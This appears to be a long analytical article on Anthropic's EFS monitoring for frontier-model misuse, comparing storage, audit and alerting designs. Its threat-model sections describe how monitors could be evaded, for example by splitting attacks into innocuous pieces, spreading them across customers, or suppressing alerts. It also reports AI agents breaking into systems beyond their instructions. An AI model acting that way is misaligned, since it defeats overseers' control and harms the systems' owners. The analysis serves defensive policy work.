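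Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said Anthropic spent hundreds of hours with customers, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, which summarized a CNBC report. Spread evenly over 100 companies, 500 hours would be five hours each, enough to collect a company's objections but not to design a security system with it. The eight ARC members probably had much more influence than most of the others. The result fits what a large bank can do, since it already has a cloud account, encryption keys and a security team to read the alerts.

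Anthropic published supportive statements from more than a dozen organizations with the announcement. Wells Fargo wrote that EFS gave it "exactly what we asked for." Snowflake, a data company, said it had helped design the system to keep customers' data in their own environment. Anthropic chose these statements and included none from a customer that was still dissatisfied. It labels several of the supporters "service partners", firms that usually earn money by helping other companies adopt the technology. Most customers could not use EFS yet, so the supporters were mainly endorsing a design.

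One of Stripe's security chiefs had endorsed the June rule. In September, Stripe said EFS "will enable us to use covered frontier models" while keeping the conversation logs in its own Amazon cloud. That suggests the June terms had prevented Stripe from using the models for at least some of its work, even though it supported monitoring in principle.

### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic says it worked with customers on an alternative because they found retention difficult. The timing supports this. Anthropic's announcement came 13 days after OpenAI's preview, which is too little time to consult more than 100 companies and work through the details with the largest US banks. The unnamed sources in the August reports and DePasquale's group both described months of work. So Anthropic must have started on a replacement before OpenAI showed its own, although OpenAI may have affected when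 Anthropic announced it.

But months of design work do not explain the interim exemption. Anthropic could have announced EFS on September 1 and kept the June rule in force until the system was ready. It must have had some reason to give up eligible customers' stored records before then.

Lost sales could be that reason. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box, predicted that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue. The DeepLearning.AI article says many businesses declined to use Fable 5 but gives no number. It also reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, a testing organization unrelated to the banks' ARC, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. That refusal deprived Anthropic of an independent test result more than of revenue.

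Mowshowitz also remarked on Fable 5's relatively low adoption, but that does not show that the storage terms were to blame. Judging by the Ramp data, price was probably the bigger problem. Two weeks after the announcement, PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic's Fable Over Data Retention* (2026) reported that the drugmaker Novo Nordisk was also limiting its use of the models. Anthropic was evidently losing some business from large customers because of the retention rule, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

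Competition fits the timing of the exemption better. Anthropic had worried in the risk report that competitors would not follow its rule, and five days later OpenAI made clear that it would not. A bank that wanted a leading model without provider-held storage could then point to OpenAI when negotiating with Anthropic. If Anthropic had kept the rule until EFS was ready, OpenAI would have had this advantage for about three months. Bloomberg's report may have added to the pressure, because customers who knew that better terms were coming had a reason to delay buying.

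The analyst Larry Dignan called Anthropic's policy an "unforced error". The criticism is fair about the order of events, since Anthropic imposed the rule on launch day and then worked out with customers what they could accept. It could have talked to the banks before the launch, or offered the exemption in June while it built EFS. Anthropic could argue that Fable 5 was its first Mythos-class model for general use, and that it did not yet know how people would misuse it. Starting with strict terms and relaxing them later is a reasonable way to handle that uncertainty, even if it annoys customers.

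The evidence that the coming share sale was a motive is weaker. The Business Index connects the two in its headline and suggests that investors may be watching mainly whether business customers trust the company. A company about to sell shares wants to show growing sales to big customers, but it also wants to avoid a public disaster in which criminals use its best model to rob a hospital. The share sale therefore gave Anthropic reasons both to keep the records and to give them up. The newsletter's subheading also misstates the timing by putting Anthropic's change "weeks before" OpenAI's move, which came first.

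Customers' objections are therefore the most likely reason EFS exists, and competition is the most likely reason Anthropic did not make eligible customers wait for it. Each commercial explanation depends on Anthropic having cared about losing large customers, so the share sale may simply have strengthened the other pressures.

### The exemption and the word "essential"

Under EFS, the records still exist and automated systems still search them, which fits the claim that retention is essential. The exemption is harder to reconcile with that claim because it relies on per-request screening, which Anthropic called insufficient in the same announcement.

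The exemption has also lasted longer than the strict rule did. Fable 5 was available for only about 65 days between its launch and September 1 because of the suspension in June. By early December, the exemption had been available for more than 90 days.

Some of its limits reduce the danger. Anthropic selects the customers, who may use Fable only for internal applications, so members of the public should not be able to send prompts through their accounts. The most capable versions, the Mythos models, are excluded, and Anthropic still keeps classifier results under ZDR.

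None of this protects much against stolen keys, because a thief can ignore the limit to internal applications. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption after misuse, but it is less likely to notice misuse without stored conversations. In its announcement, Anthropic did not estimate how much risk the exemption would add.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that it considers retention less important than its risk report did. It still wants to require retention in the long run, but it was willing to suspend the requirement for three months so that its most cautious customers didn't have to keep waiting for Fable. "Essential" is therefore too strong a word for this safeguard, though suspending it can be sensible if the chance of a serious attack through these accounts during the transition is small.

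The exemption also makes Anthropic more dependent on its real-time classifiers. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks. If a similar gap affected exempt traffic, Anthropic could not check the conversations it had missed, whereas the 30-day rule would have let it check the last month of them.

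## Enterprise Frontier Safeguards: how the replacement works

A customer that moves from the interim exemption to EFS starts keeping records again, now in its own cloud storage. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic opened EFS in public beta on November 23, but only to organizations it considers eligible, which receive setup instructions.

EFS keeps the real-time classifiers that already screened each ZDR customer request individually, and adds an automated monitor that reads many stored requests together. The monitor alerts the customer if it finds a suspicious pattern. Anthropic said in September that these patterns include work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and signs that outsiders have obtained a customer's credentials.

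The monitor can also detect when a customer's own AI agents do things nobody asked for. Suppose an employee tells an agent to compile a sales report, but the agent lacks permission to open one of the databases. If the agent exploits a software flaw to get in, the employee may see only the finished report. Pogorelec cites unauthorized access to internal databases as an example of what the monitoring can reveal.

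### A stolen key, from the first request to the Safety Case

Suppose an insurer uses Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's Claude Platform to summarize claims. It has chosen to keep the records in its own Amazon S3 storage, under its own encryption key, with no human review by Anthropic. Someone steals the insurer's API key and, over three nights, uses it to send 60 requests about a hospital chain's computer network.

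1. **Claude answers.** The real-time classifiers check each request and stop a few. The rest look like routine network administration, so Claude responds to them.
2. **The record goes to the insurer.** Anthropic's system sends the prompts and responses to the insurer's storage as what Anthropic calls "Sealed Safety Data". Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, according to Pogorelec.
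3. **The monitor reads recent traffic.** It analyzes a rolling window, which means that new records keep entering the period under review while the oldest drop out. By the third night, the window contains the thief's requests alongside the insurer's usual claims summaries, and the change of subject stands out.
4. **EFS creates a Safety Case.** This is an alert record for the insurer's security team, which can retrieve it from the insurer's storage or through an API.
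5. **The insurer investigates.** Its team opens the stored conversations, finds that no employee works on hospital networks, and cancels the key.
6. **The insurer decides what to tell Anthropic.** In its September announcement, Anthropic described no duty to report the outcome. It said the flags go to the customer and "their people take it from there".

A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses. It presumably includes the time and some way to identify the traffic, because the security team could not find the right conversations without them.

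Leaving out the text makes the alert safer to share. Customers can send Safety Cases to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects alerts from across a company. Many employees, and sometimes outside contractors, can read those alerts. If a Safety Case quoted a privileged memo, all of them could see it. The insurer can, however, limit access to the stored conversations to two or three investigators.

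The transfer to the customer's storage could also fail. If an engineer at the insurer accidentally removed Anthropic's permission to write files there, Anthropic would have to hold the record longer, discard it or refuse the request. Holding it would weaken the promise of zero retention, and refusing requests could shut down the insurer's claims software. A customer should find out which of these Anthropic would do before relying on EFS.

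### What reaches Anthropic, and what happens if nobody investigates

On the Claude Platform, Anthropic's systems process the insurer's text when Claude answers and again when the monitor reads the stored record. In Anthropic's announcement, Wells Fargo said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." According to Pogorelec, only automated safety systems may read the conversations on the provider's side, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot.

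That limit applies to the content of conversations. On Anthropic's own platforms, its software creates the Safety Cases, so the company could still count them or record their type without reading any text. OpenAI says its staff receive the category and severity of each PSP alert. Anthropic said in September that flags go "directly to the customer", which does not rule out its own staff receiving similar information. Customers concerned about this may want to ask Anthropic.

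If the insurer never opens the Safety Case, the thief could continue until the real-time classifiers stop the requests, the insurer changes its key, or Anthropic suspends the account for breaking its usage policy. Anthropic's September announcement includes no deadline for responding to an alert and no penalty for ignoring one, and it doesn't suggest that a Safety Case blocks the account by itself. With human review off, Anthropic couldn't read the conversations before deciding whether to suspend the account, unless the insurer shared them.

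The insurer could reduce this danger by programming its own systems to disable a key whenever it receives a Safety Case about possible credential theft. That would stop a thief even at three in the morning, but a false alarm would also stop the claims software. A company could give each application its own key so that one alert doesn't shut down everything.

### The three optional parts

Customers can choose each of the three main parts of EFS separately. None of them changes how the model behaves, what the API costs or how many requests a customer may send.

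| Option | What the customer gains | What the customer takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Its own storage | Records sit in its own cloud account | The cloud bill and control of access |
| Its own encryption key | It can make the records unreadable by withdrawing the key | Managing the key, and losing one API function on Covered Models |
| No human review by Anthropic | Anthropic's staff do not read flagged conversations | Investigating alerts, and losing two API functions |

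EFS is a form of ZDR only because of the storage option. A company that used its own key but left the records with Anthropic would have 30-day retention with better encryption. It could cut off access in an emergency, but it would still have to tell its clients that Anthropic stored their data. The payroll company in the earlier example would still have to send its 400 notices.

A small software company might instead want to keep records in its own storage and have Anthropic's reviewers check the flags. In September, Anthropic presented the options as independent, which would allow this. But Pogorelec writes that provider staff cannot review conversations under the beta's ZDR arrangement. A company without a security team should therefore confirm that it can keep Anthropic's reviewers before it moves its records.

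According to Anthropic, a customer can apply EFS to a workspace, and the new terms start only once the setup takes effect. An insurer that sent a client's file immediately after turning on EFS might therefore send it under the old terms. The insurer would be safer sending a harmless test prompt first and waiting for the record to appear in its own storage. This would show that the transfer works, but it could not prove that Anthropic had kept no copy.

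### How the monitor reads encrypted records

Records are encrypted under the customer's key. The customer lets the monitoring software use that key, because the software cannot search text that it cannot read.

In its general guide to customer-managed keys, Anthropic says that an organization creates the key in Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's key management service and lets Anthropic use it to encrypt certain data. The cloud provider's audit logs record every operation Anthropic performs with the key. If EFS follows the common design in which the key management service unlocks records for authorized programs, the insurer would authorize the monitor to decrypt each record in memory and analyze it.

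As with PSP, the customer still relies on the company that runs the monitor, here Anthropic or a cloud provider, to control what the software does after it decrypts a conversation.

The audit log gives the customer some independent evidence. With its own key, the insurer can see when the monitor used it and look for unusual activity. If the monitor normally unlocks 50,000 records a day and one day unlocks a million, the insurer can ask why. The log cannot show what the monitor did with the text, so it would not reveal misuse if the monitor read the normal number of records.

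If the insurer withdrew the key, the monitor could no longer read the stored records. The insurer would then be using a Covered Model without cross-request monitoring, which the 30-day rule exists to prevent, so Anthropic would have good reason to block the insurer's access. Withdrawing the key is useful if the insurer suspects someone has broken into the monitor, but the insurer would probably have to switch to an older Claude model until the problem is solved.

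### How long the customer must keep the records

The minimum retention period under EFS is most likely 30 days. Anthropic's developer documentation says the 30-day requirement applies wherever the company offers Covered Models. It describes EFS as a way for eligible organizations to use those models and gives no different period for it.

The Stack reported in September that customers would store the data "under their own retention policies". This could mean that customers set their own policies but must still keep the data for at least 30 days, or that they may delete it sooner. The first reading fits Anthropic's documentation better, and it also fits the August reports that businesses would have to keep 30 days of data in their own cloud.

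A company should therefore plan for 30 days and get any shorter period in writing. It should also check its existing deletion rules. If a law firm automatically deletes temporary files after seven days and puts EFS records in the same storage, the monitor will have only seven days of records to search instead of 30. Keeping the records for a year would satisfy a 30-day minimum, but it would leave many more confidential documents for an intruder to steal.

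### Can Anthropic still keep flagged conversations for two years?

According to its documentation, Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, with no exception for EFS customers. Anthropic states in the heading that this applies "regardless of arrangement". The text below the heading refers to "ZDR or HIPAA arrangements", and elsewhere on the same page Anthropic uses "ZDR" for both the legacy form and EFS.

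This seems to conflict with the promise, as Pogorelec reports it, that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners retain copies after the transfer. The two could be compatible if they concern different flags. A real-time classifier might flag a request while Anthropic still has the text, and Anthropic could keep that copy. The cross-request monitor finds misuse in records already in the customer's storage, so Anthropic would not need its own copy. Or Anthropic may have written the two-year exception for Legacy ZDR and not revised it.

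A customer should assume the exception applies unless its contract says otherwise. For example, if a classifier wrongly flags a bank employee's question about fraud as an attempt to commit it, the bank might believe that the only copy of the conversation is in its own storage while Anthropic keeps another until 2028. The bank should ask Anthropic to exclude EFS traffic from the exception, or at least to notify it whenever Anthropic keeps a flagged conversation.

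### Differences between platforms

In September, Anthropic said the controls were designed to work the same way through every supplier. The main difference in the beta is who runs the monitor. Google offers Claude in two forms, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google.

| Platform | Who operates the monitoring | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Anthropic | Public beta |
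| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Public beta |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google | Public beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Public beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not yet available | "Coming soon", according to Pogorelec |

According to Pogorelec, all data on Bedrock and the Google-managed service stays within the cloud company's environment. That should resolve the concern Bedrock customers had in June, when Amazon warned them that their data would leave its security boundary. A bank that has already approved Amazon as a supplier could use Bedrock without sending its conversations to Anthropic. It would need to ask Amazon, rather than Anthropic, how the monitor works and who can change it.

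Microsoft customers have fewer choices. In September, Anthropic said customers could keep the records in Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage, but Pogorelec mentions only Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage for the beta. A company that keeps everything on Azure can wait for Foundry support, using the interim exemption if Anthropic grants it. Otherwise it would have to buy Claude elsewhere and open a storage account with Amazon or Google, which means approving another supplier for its most sensitive data.

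Anthropic also said in September that EFS would support Claude Enterprise and Claude Code, but Pogorelec lists neither among the places where the beta is available. Claude Code can send its requests through the API, but a company whose employees use Claude Enterprise would need to check that EFS covers them before assuming that their conversations go to its own storage.

### Functions that stop working

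Moving to EFS removes some features that developers may already depend on. Anthropic's published list of them covers customers who use its API directly, so companies on Bedrock or Google Cloud need to check with their supplier.

| Function | Under Legacy ZDR | Under EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Batch processing | Available, but Anthropic stores the data for 29 days | The API refuses new batches |
| Claude Managed Agents, run by Anthropic | Outside the ZDR agreement; transcripts remain until the customer deletes them | Anthropic does not run sessions |
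| Self-hosted Managed Agents | Eligible | Not eligible |
| Structured outputs | Available; Anthropic stores the format for up to 24 hours after its last use | Unavailable on Covered Models if the customer uses its own key |
| Message threads | The API blocks some requests | The API blocks some requests |

A customer that turns off Anthropic's human review loses batch processing and the agents run by Anthropic, even if it doesn't use the rest of EFS. Batch processing requires Anthropic to hold many requests until it has answered them all, which conflicts with a promise to store nothing. Refusing new batches is less convenient than the Legacy ZDR approach but safer, because an engineer can't accidentally leave thousands of documents in Anthropic's storage.

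Managed Agents is a service in which Anthropic runs long tasks for the customer and keeps a transcript of each session. On November 12, Anthropic introduced a private beta of a version that customers can run in their own cloud or on their own premises (*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). The beta qualifies only for Legacy ZDR, which normally excludes the Fable models. A customer with the interim exemption may be able to use the beta with the Fable models, but would lose that option when it moved to EFS.

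Companies can still build their own agents under EFS. Their software would call Claude through the ordinary API, carry out each step on the company's computers and send the result back. The monitor could then read those requests like any others. This takes more engineering than using Anthropic's service, since the company has to write and maintain the software that runs each task.

Structured outputs make Claude's reply fit a format that another program can read. The insurer might require every claims summary to contain a date, an amount and a policy number, in that order. To enforce the format, Anthropic converts it into a set of rules, which it stores briefly and separately from the prompt. Anthropic says these stored formats do not get the same protections as prompts and responses under its health-data arrangement. A similar gap in encryption may explain why customers who use their own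 keys lose structured outputs on Covered Models, though Anthropic gives no reason on the page.

The insurer could instead describe the format in its prompt, check each reply with its own software and ask again when a reply doesn't fit. If 2% of replies failed the check, it would repeat about 1,000 of every 50,000 requests. Developers who use "strict" tool calls, which make Claude's instructions to other software follow an exact format, will probably have the same problem because those calls rely on the same system.

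Message threads let a developer continue a conversation without resending earlier messages. Anthropic keeps each thread encrypted in memory for at most an hour after its last use. When the API rejects a thread, the developer can send the whole conversation with each request instead.

Some other functions keep working but fall outside EFS, including uploaded files, which remain until the customer deletes them or they expire, and the containers in which Claude runs code. Recent versions of web search also run code by default to filter results, so the insurer could leave data in a container just by letting Claude search the web. Developers can prevent this by turning off the filtering. The API does not reliably block these functions, so a company with strict rules should block them in its own software.

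Anthropic's health-data agreement generally excludes beta features unless Anthropic lists them as eligible, so a hospital should get written confirmation that its agreement covers EFS before sending patient records through it.

### What EFS costs

Anthropic charges nothing for EFS. The cloud company bills the customer for storing, writing and reading the records, and for transferring data out of its network.

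If the insurer's prompts and responses total one billion tokens a day, they take up about 4 GB. A token is a short piece of text, about four characters in English, and each character takes about one byte. Over 30 days that comes to about 120 GB, which would fit on an ordinary phone.

At 20,000 tokens per request, the insurer sends 50,000 requests a day and 1.5 million a month. The following estimate assumes prices close to what large cloud companies have typically charged in the US:

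- Storage: 2.5 cents per GB each month
- Data transfer out: 9 cents per GB
- Writing records: half a cent per 1,000
- Reading records: 0.04 cents per 1,000
- Using the encryption key: 3 cents per 10,000 operations

The bill depends mostly on how often the monitor reads each record. It might read a record once, or it might search the whole 30-day window again every day.

| Monthly cost | Each record read once | Whole window read daily |
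|---|---|---|
| Storage | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Data transfer | $10.80 | $324.00 |
| Writing records | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Reading records | $0.60 | $18.00 |
| Encryption key | $9.00 | $139.50 |
| Total | $30.90 | $492.00 |

Even the higher figure is small for a company of this size. At only $1 per million tokens, the insurer would pay $30,000 a month for the model. It could also avoid the transfer charge if the monitor ran in the same cloud region as the storage, since cloud companies often don't charge for moving data within a region.

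Images would raise the bill because they take up much more space per token than text. If each image counts as 1,500 tokens and takes up one megabyte, and images make up a tenth of the insurer's tokens, the insurer would send about 67,000 images a day. Its 30-day record would grow from 120 GB to about 2,100 GB. Storing this record and transferring it once would cost about $240 a month.

Reviewing alerts would probably cost far more. Suppose the insurer's 1.5 million monthly requests form 150,000 sessions, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The security team would have to check 150 false alarms a month. If each check takes half an hour and staff cost $100 an hour, the work would take 75 hours and cost $7,500. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would take 750 hours, more than four full-time employees could work in a month, and cost $75,000.

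The real number could be much lower, because EFS might combine many suspicious sessions into one Safety Case. Anthropic did not give a false alarm rate in its September announcement, so a customer cannot estimate its staffing needs without trying the system. A sensible trial would start with one workspace and record how many cases arrive in a month and how long each takes to check.

Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about 730 hours a month, which costs a customer $73,000 at the same hourly rate, regardless of the number of alerts. A bank with an existing team avoids most of this cost, but a 30-person software company might hire an outside security firm and would then have to decide whether that firm may read the stored conversations.

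Losing batch processing could also cost more than the storage. If batches cost half as much as ordinary requests, and the insurer had been sending half its tokens in batches, its model bill at $1 per million tokens would rise from $22,500 to $30,000 a month. The extra $7,500 is about 15 times the higher cloud bill. The insurer could avoid some of the increase by sending work that doesn't need Fable to an older Claude model in a workspace without EFS, if its clients allow Anthropic to store the batches.

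## What each arrangement protects and what it can miss

A flag is useful only if it reaches someone willing and able to stop the misuse. Under the 30-day rule the flag usually goes to Anthropic, and under EFS it goes to the customer. The EFS row in the table below assumes that the customer buys Claude directly from Anthropic and has turned on all three options.

| Arrangement | Who holds the records | Who holds the keys | Who or what can read them | Who receives a flag | Who can act on it |
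|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ZDR | Nobody, though Anthropic may keep flagged sessions | Presumably Anthropic, for flagged sessions | Classifiers, while Claude answers; presumably Anthropic's reviewers, for flagged sessions | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 30-day rule | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform | The same company, unless the customer adds its own key | Automated systems; approved reviewers, after a flag | Anthropic, or Amazon on Bedrock | Anthropic, or Amazon on Bedrock |
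| Interim exemption | As under ordinary ZDR | As under ordinary ZDR | As under ordinary ZDR | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| EFS | The customer | The customer | The automated monitor; the customer's investigators | The customer | The customer; Anthropic can also suspend the account |
| PSP | The customer, for referred or sampled interactions | The customer, if it turns on its own keys | OpenAI's automated reviewer; the customer's investigators | The customer; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer and OpenAI |

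Ordinary ZDR gives the most privacy because no copy of unflagged traffic exists for anyone to steal or demand in court. The security firm Security Arsenal points out that EFS gives similar protection against a break-in at Anthropic. But a break-in at the customer becomes more damaging, because the intruder may find a month of prompts in one place.

### An outsider with stolen credentials

EFS works best when a thief is using a customer's key, because the customer is a victim who wants to act and knows which traffic is its own. PSP should work about as well if it records enough of the thief's requests. OpenAI also receives a signal, which helps if nobody at the customer is watching the alerts.

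Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic can see the pattern and wants to stop it, but it may have to ask the customer whether the requests were authorized. Under ordinary ZDR or the interim exemption, nobody sees the pattern unless individual requests set off a classifier. The customer can log the prompts its own software sends, but that log would miss a thief's requests, which would normally go straight to the API from another computer. EFS records include those requests because Anthropic's system, not the customer's software, sends each record to storage.

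An intruder who controls a company's cloud account might also be able to delete its EFS records or hide the alerts, a weakness that Anthropic-held records don't have. Some of the thieves in Anthropic's September threat report got their keys by breaking into companies. To reduce this risk, the company could keep the records in a separate cloud account, block early deletion and send Safety Cases to a system that the first account's administrators can't change.

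### A dishonest employee

Suppose an engineer at a bank plans to steal from it and uses Fable to look for weaknesses in its payment system. Anthropic's reviewers would struggle to tell this from authorized testing. EFS and PSP send the flag to the bank, which is the right organization to receive it because it can check whether anyone assigned the engineer the work.

A Safety Case could still reach the wrong person. If the engineer belongs to the team that reads the alerts, he can close his own case. The bank should send each Safety Case to at least two people and make sure none of them can delete the records.

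The monitor may also miss less technical wrongdoing, because it looks mainly for serious misuse such as cyberattacks. An employee who uses Claude to write fake invoices might not trigger it.

Under ordinary ZDR, the employer needs its own logs. Anthropic's Compliance API gives companies access to records of their employees' activity, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it doesn't capture ZDR-covered sessions on employees' computers. OpenAI makes its ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, which is hard to do without a record of what those users asked.

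### A customer that is itself the wrongdoer

The 30-day rule is much better than EFS if the customer's managers approve the misuse. Suppose the managers of a consulting firm tell staff to use Fable to break into a competitor's network. Under the rule, Anthropic would hold the conversations, its reviewers could read the flagged ones, and the firm could not delete them. Under EFS, the firm would receive the Safety Case and could ignore it.

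One endorsement Anthropic published in September praises EFS for giving the customer "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected." An honest company would use that control to investigate, but the consulting firm could use it to hide the evidence.

PSP falls in between, because OpenAI at least learns the category and severity of the alert and can suspend the firm.

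The EFS beta may give Anthropic more information than the September announcement suggested. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. That would help with honest customers, but the consulting firm would report a false alarm, and Anthropic could not check this without the transcripts. If Anthropic knew how many Safety Cases each customer received, it could at least question a firm that dismissed 40 in a row.

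Anthropic can reply that the monitor is one of several safeguards. It also checks an organization's eligibility before granting EFS, screens each request with real-time classifiers and can suspend accounts that break its usage policy.

Eligibility checks probably help most, because few criminal groups could pass as a regulated bank. In the earlier invented example, one account in 10,000 was hostile. At that rate, 3,000 EFS customers would include 0.3 hostile ones on average, and a check that kept out nine in ten hostile applicants would reduce that average to 0.03. But Anthropic cannot tell at sign-up what a firm's managers will approve a year later.

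The classifiers would stop the crudest requests, but the firm could divide the work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic needs evidence to suspend a customer, and with only a few classifier flags and none of the surrounding conversations, it would often have to choose between cutting off a possibly innocent customer and waiting.

This gap probably matters less than the advantage EFS has with stolen keys. Anthropic has documented thieves using companies' keys, but none of the campaigns it has cited is known to involve an approved ZDR customer attacking someone else. The main exception is biological weapons, where even one missed case could be catastrophic.

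### A campaign spread over several customers

Suppose someone steals keys from five companies and uses them to attack one hospital, sending four suspicious requests through each. In the earlier example, each independent suspicious request doubled the odds that an account was hostile. After four requests, the odds at each company would be about 1 to 625, so someone looking at one company's records would have little reason to act. If a monitor could link all 20 requests, the odds would be about 105 to 1.

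The 30-day rule is the best arrangement for finding this attack because Anthropic can compare its direct customers' records in one place. Anthropic might still see only some of the 20 requests if the others came through Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform. An attacker who also used another developer's model would hide more of the campaign.

EFS divides the records further by keeping a separate store for each customer. In September, Anthropic promised "monitoring across time and accounts", but this could mean several accounts within one company. To compare companies, the monitor could save a coded version of each target's web address and look for matches. Anthropic would then keep information derived from its customers' prompts, and an alert to one company could reveal something about another. Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement whether EFS does anything like this.

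Products built on Claude make the problem harder. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, said in its endorsement that under EFS "customer data and identities never leave our side." This protects its customers' privacy, but if the same attacker used Cognition and two similar products, Anthropic might see three unrelated businesses.

OpenAI receives alert labels from all its PSP customers, so it might notice five cyberattack alerts in one night. The labels alone would not show that all five concerned the same hospital.

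Customers could partly solve this themselves by comparing their Safety Cases, but they would have the same difficulty as OpenAI unless the cases included some sign of the target.

### AI agents that exceed their instructions

EFS is also meant to catch agents that do things their users never asked for, such as breaking into a database to finish a report. These cases may not involve a dishonest person, so checking customers' identities doesn't help.

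Per-request screening can catch some of these cases if the request still includes the agent's earlier steps. On long tasks, though, developers may clear or condense old steps to save space, and Anthropic offers API functions for both. By the time the agent breaks into the database, its latest request may no longer contain the instruction it violated. A monitor with the earlier records can still compare that instruction with the agent's actions.

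The customer is better placed to limit the damage because it knows what the employee asked for and which databases the agent was allowed to open, and it can cut off the agent's access. Unlike the consulting firm's managers, it usually has a strong reason to act.

Anthropic has more to learn from the case than the customer does. A customer can restrict an agent, but only Anthropic can retrain Claude. Anthropic is also better able to notice that a rare problem is widespread. Suppose Claude breaks into something it shouldn't in one of every 100,000 sessions. A customer with 150,000 sessions a month would see one or two cases and might treat each as a fluke. Two hundred such customers would have about 300 cases a month in total, and if they reported a tenth of them, Anthropic would have 30 to study.

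Such behavior has already occurred in cybersecurity tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It then began an in-depth analysis and planned an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If a similar incident happened at an EFS customer, Anthropic would need that customer's help to analyze it in the same way.

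The customer might hesitate to tell a supplier that an agent had got into its clients' accounts. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic has also promised not to train models or classifiers on EFS conversations.

A short standard report could give Anthropic much of what it needs without any confidential text, by listing the model, the tool the agent used and the restriction the agent got around. Anthropic can also look for similar behavior in the traffic it stores for customers on ordinary terms, but that would be only a partial substitute, because agents with access to a bank's payment systems are more likely to run at companies that want EFS.

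### What customers must take on trust

The promise that no staff can read an EFS customer's conversations depends on software that Anthropic or a cloud company controls. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you," according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

A direct customer therefore has to trust that Anthropic discards its own copy after sending the record, that no conversation text leaves the monitor, and that no employee can alter the monitor to copy that text. The customer can't use its key log to confirm any of these promises.

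MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, calls EFS "closer to zero data custody, with Anthropic keeping a standing read permission." That fairly describes the software's access, but it does not mean that Anthropic's staff can browse the records.

A company can also be honest but wrong about its own controls. When Anthropic discovered the long gap in its biological and chemical classifiers, it concluded that similar problems were more likely to exist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". The gap was in misuse filters, but privacy controls can also fail unnoticed.

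### What an outside audit could prove

An auditor could read the monitor's code, check who can change it and try to extract a conversation. The auditor could also send prompts containing unique phrases through a test account and later search Anthropic's systems for them. Finding a phrase after the transfer would show that Anthropic had kept a copy. If the search found nothing, that would be good evidence that Anthropic was keeping its promise, but not proof, because the auditor might have missed a place where copies could be stored. An engineer could also change the system after the audit.

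As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. OpenAI says in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* that independent third parties regularly audit its infrastructure, including by simulating attacks, but a customer would still need to know whether those audits covered PSP.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) introduced four outside assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. These assessors might be able to tell the public whether PSP catches misuse. A privacy audit would instead have to determine whether anyone at OpenAI could access the conversations.

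### Confidential computing and Cohere's Model Vault

Confidential computing would let customers check some of these promises themselves, and keep checking them. It is meant to keep a prompt secret during processing, even from a provider with full administrative control of the servers, as the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains.

Cohere added this protection to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer its own dedicated deployment of Cohere's models, in September 2026. Kerner describes how it works:

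1. When the system starts, an Intel service checks that its hardware and software match an approved configuration.
2. The customer sends an encrypted prompt, which stays encrypted until it reaches the protected part of the machine.
3. The processor and the Nvidia graphics chips decrypt the prompt inside that protected part and run the model.
4. The customer receives an encrypted answer, which only it can decrypt, and an attestation report identifying the hardware, software and security policies.

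Cohere plans to publish the full code that runs its models so auditors can confirm that the code doesn't log or export data. Kerner found it unclear whether the system is verified at every request or only when it starts.

That difference matters because software can change after startup. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that an attestation typically covers only what the hardware measured at launch. On the company's platform, two different programs on the same machine would have identical attestations, so the company had to add another way to identify each program before giving it a key. In a badly designed version of EFS, an attestation could similarly prove that an approved machine had started, but not that the approved monitor was reading a bank's records.

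In a well-designed version, if an Anthropic engineer altered the monitor to copy conversations, the altered monitor would get no key. Claude would also have to run on protected hardware, or the prompts would be exposed while it answered.

*OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential AI systems, lists Anthropic with Google and Apple as companies that have made their own designs using protected hardware. But Anthropic's September announcement didn't mention using such hardware for EFS.

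*OpenPcc* also warns that Google's system is hard for outsiders to verify because it is closed. Anthropic would have a good reason to keep its monitor closed too, since publishing the code could show attackers what to avoid. Instead of publishing it, Anthropic could let an auditor inspect the code privately and publish a digital fingerprint of the approved version, which customers could compare with the attestation.

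Another method, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. This would remove the need to trust protected hardware, but *OpenPcc* cites a system that produces only about 0.2 tokens per second. A 500-token answer would take about 42 minutes, so protected hardware is the practical choice for now.

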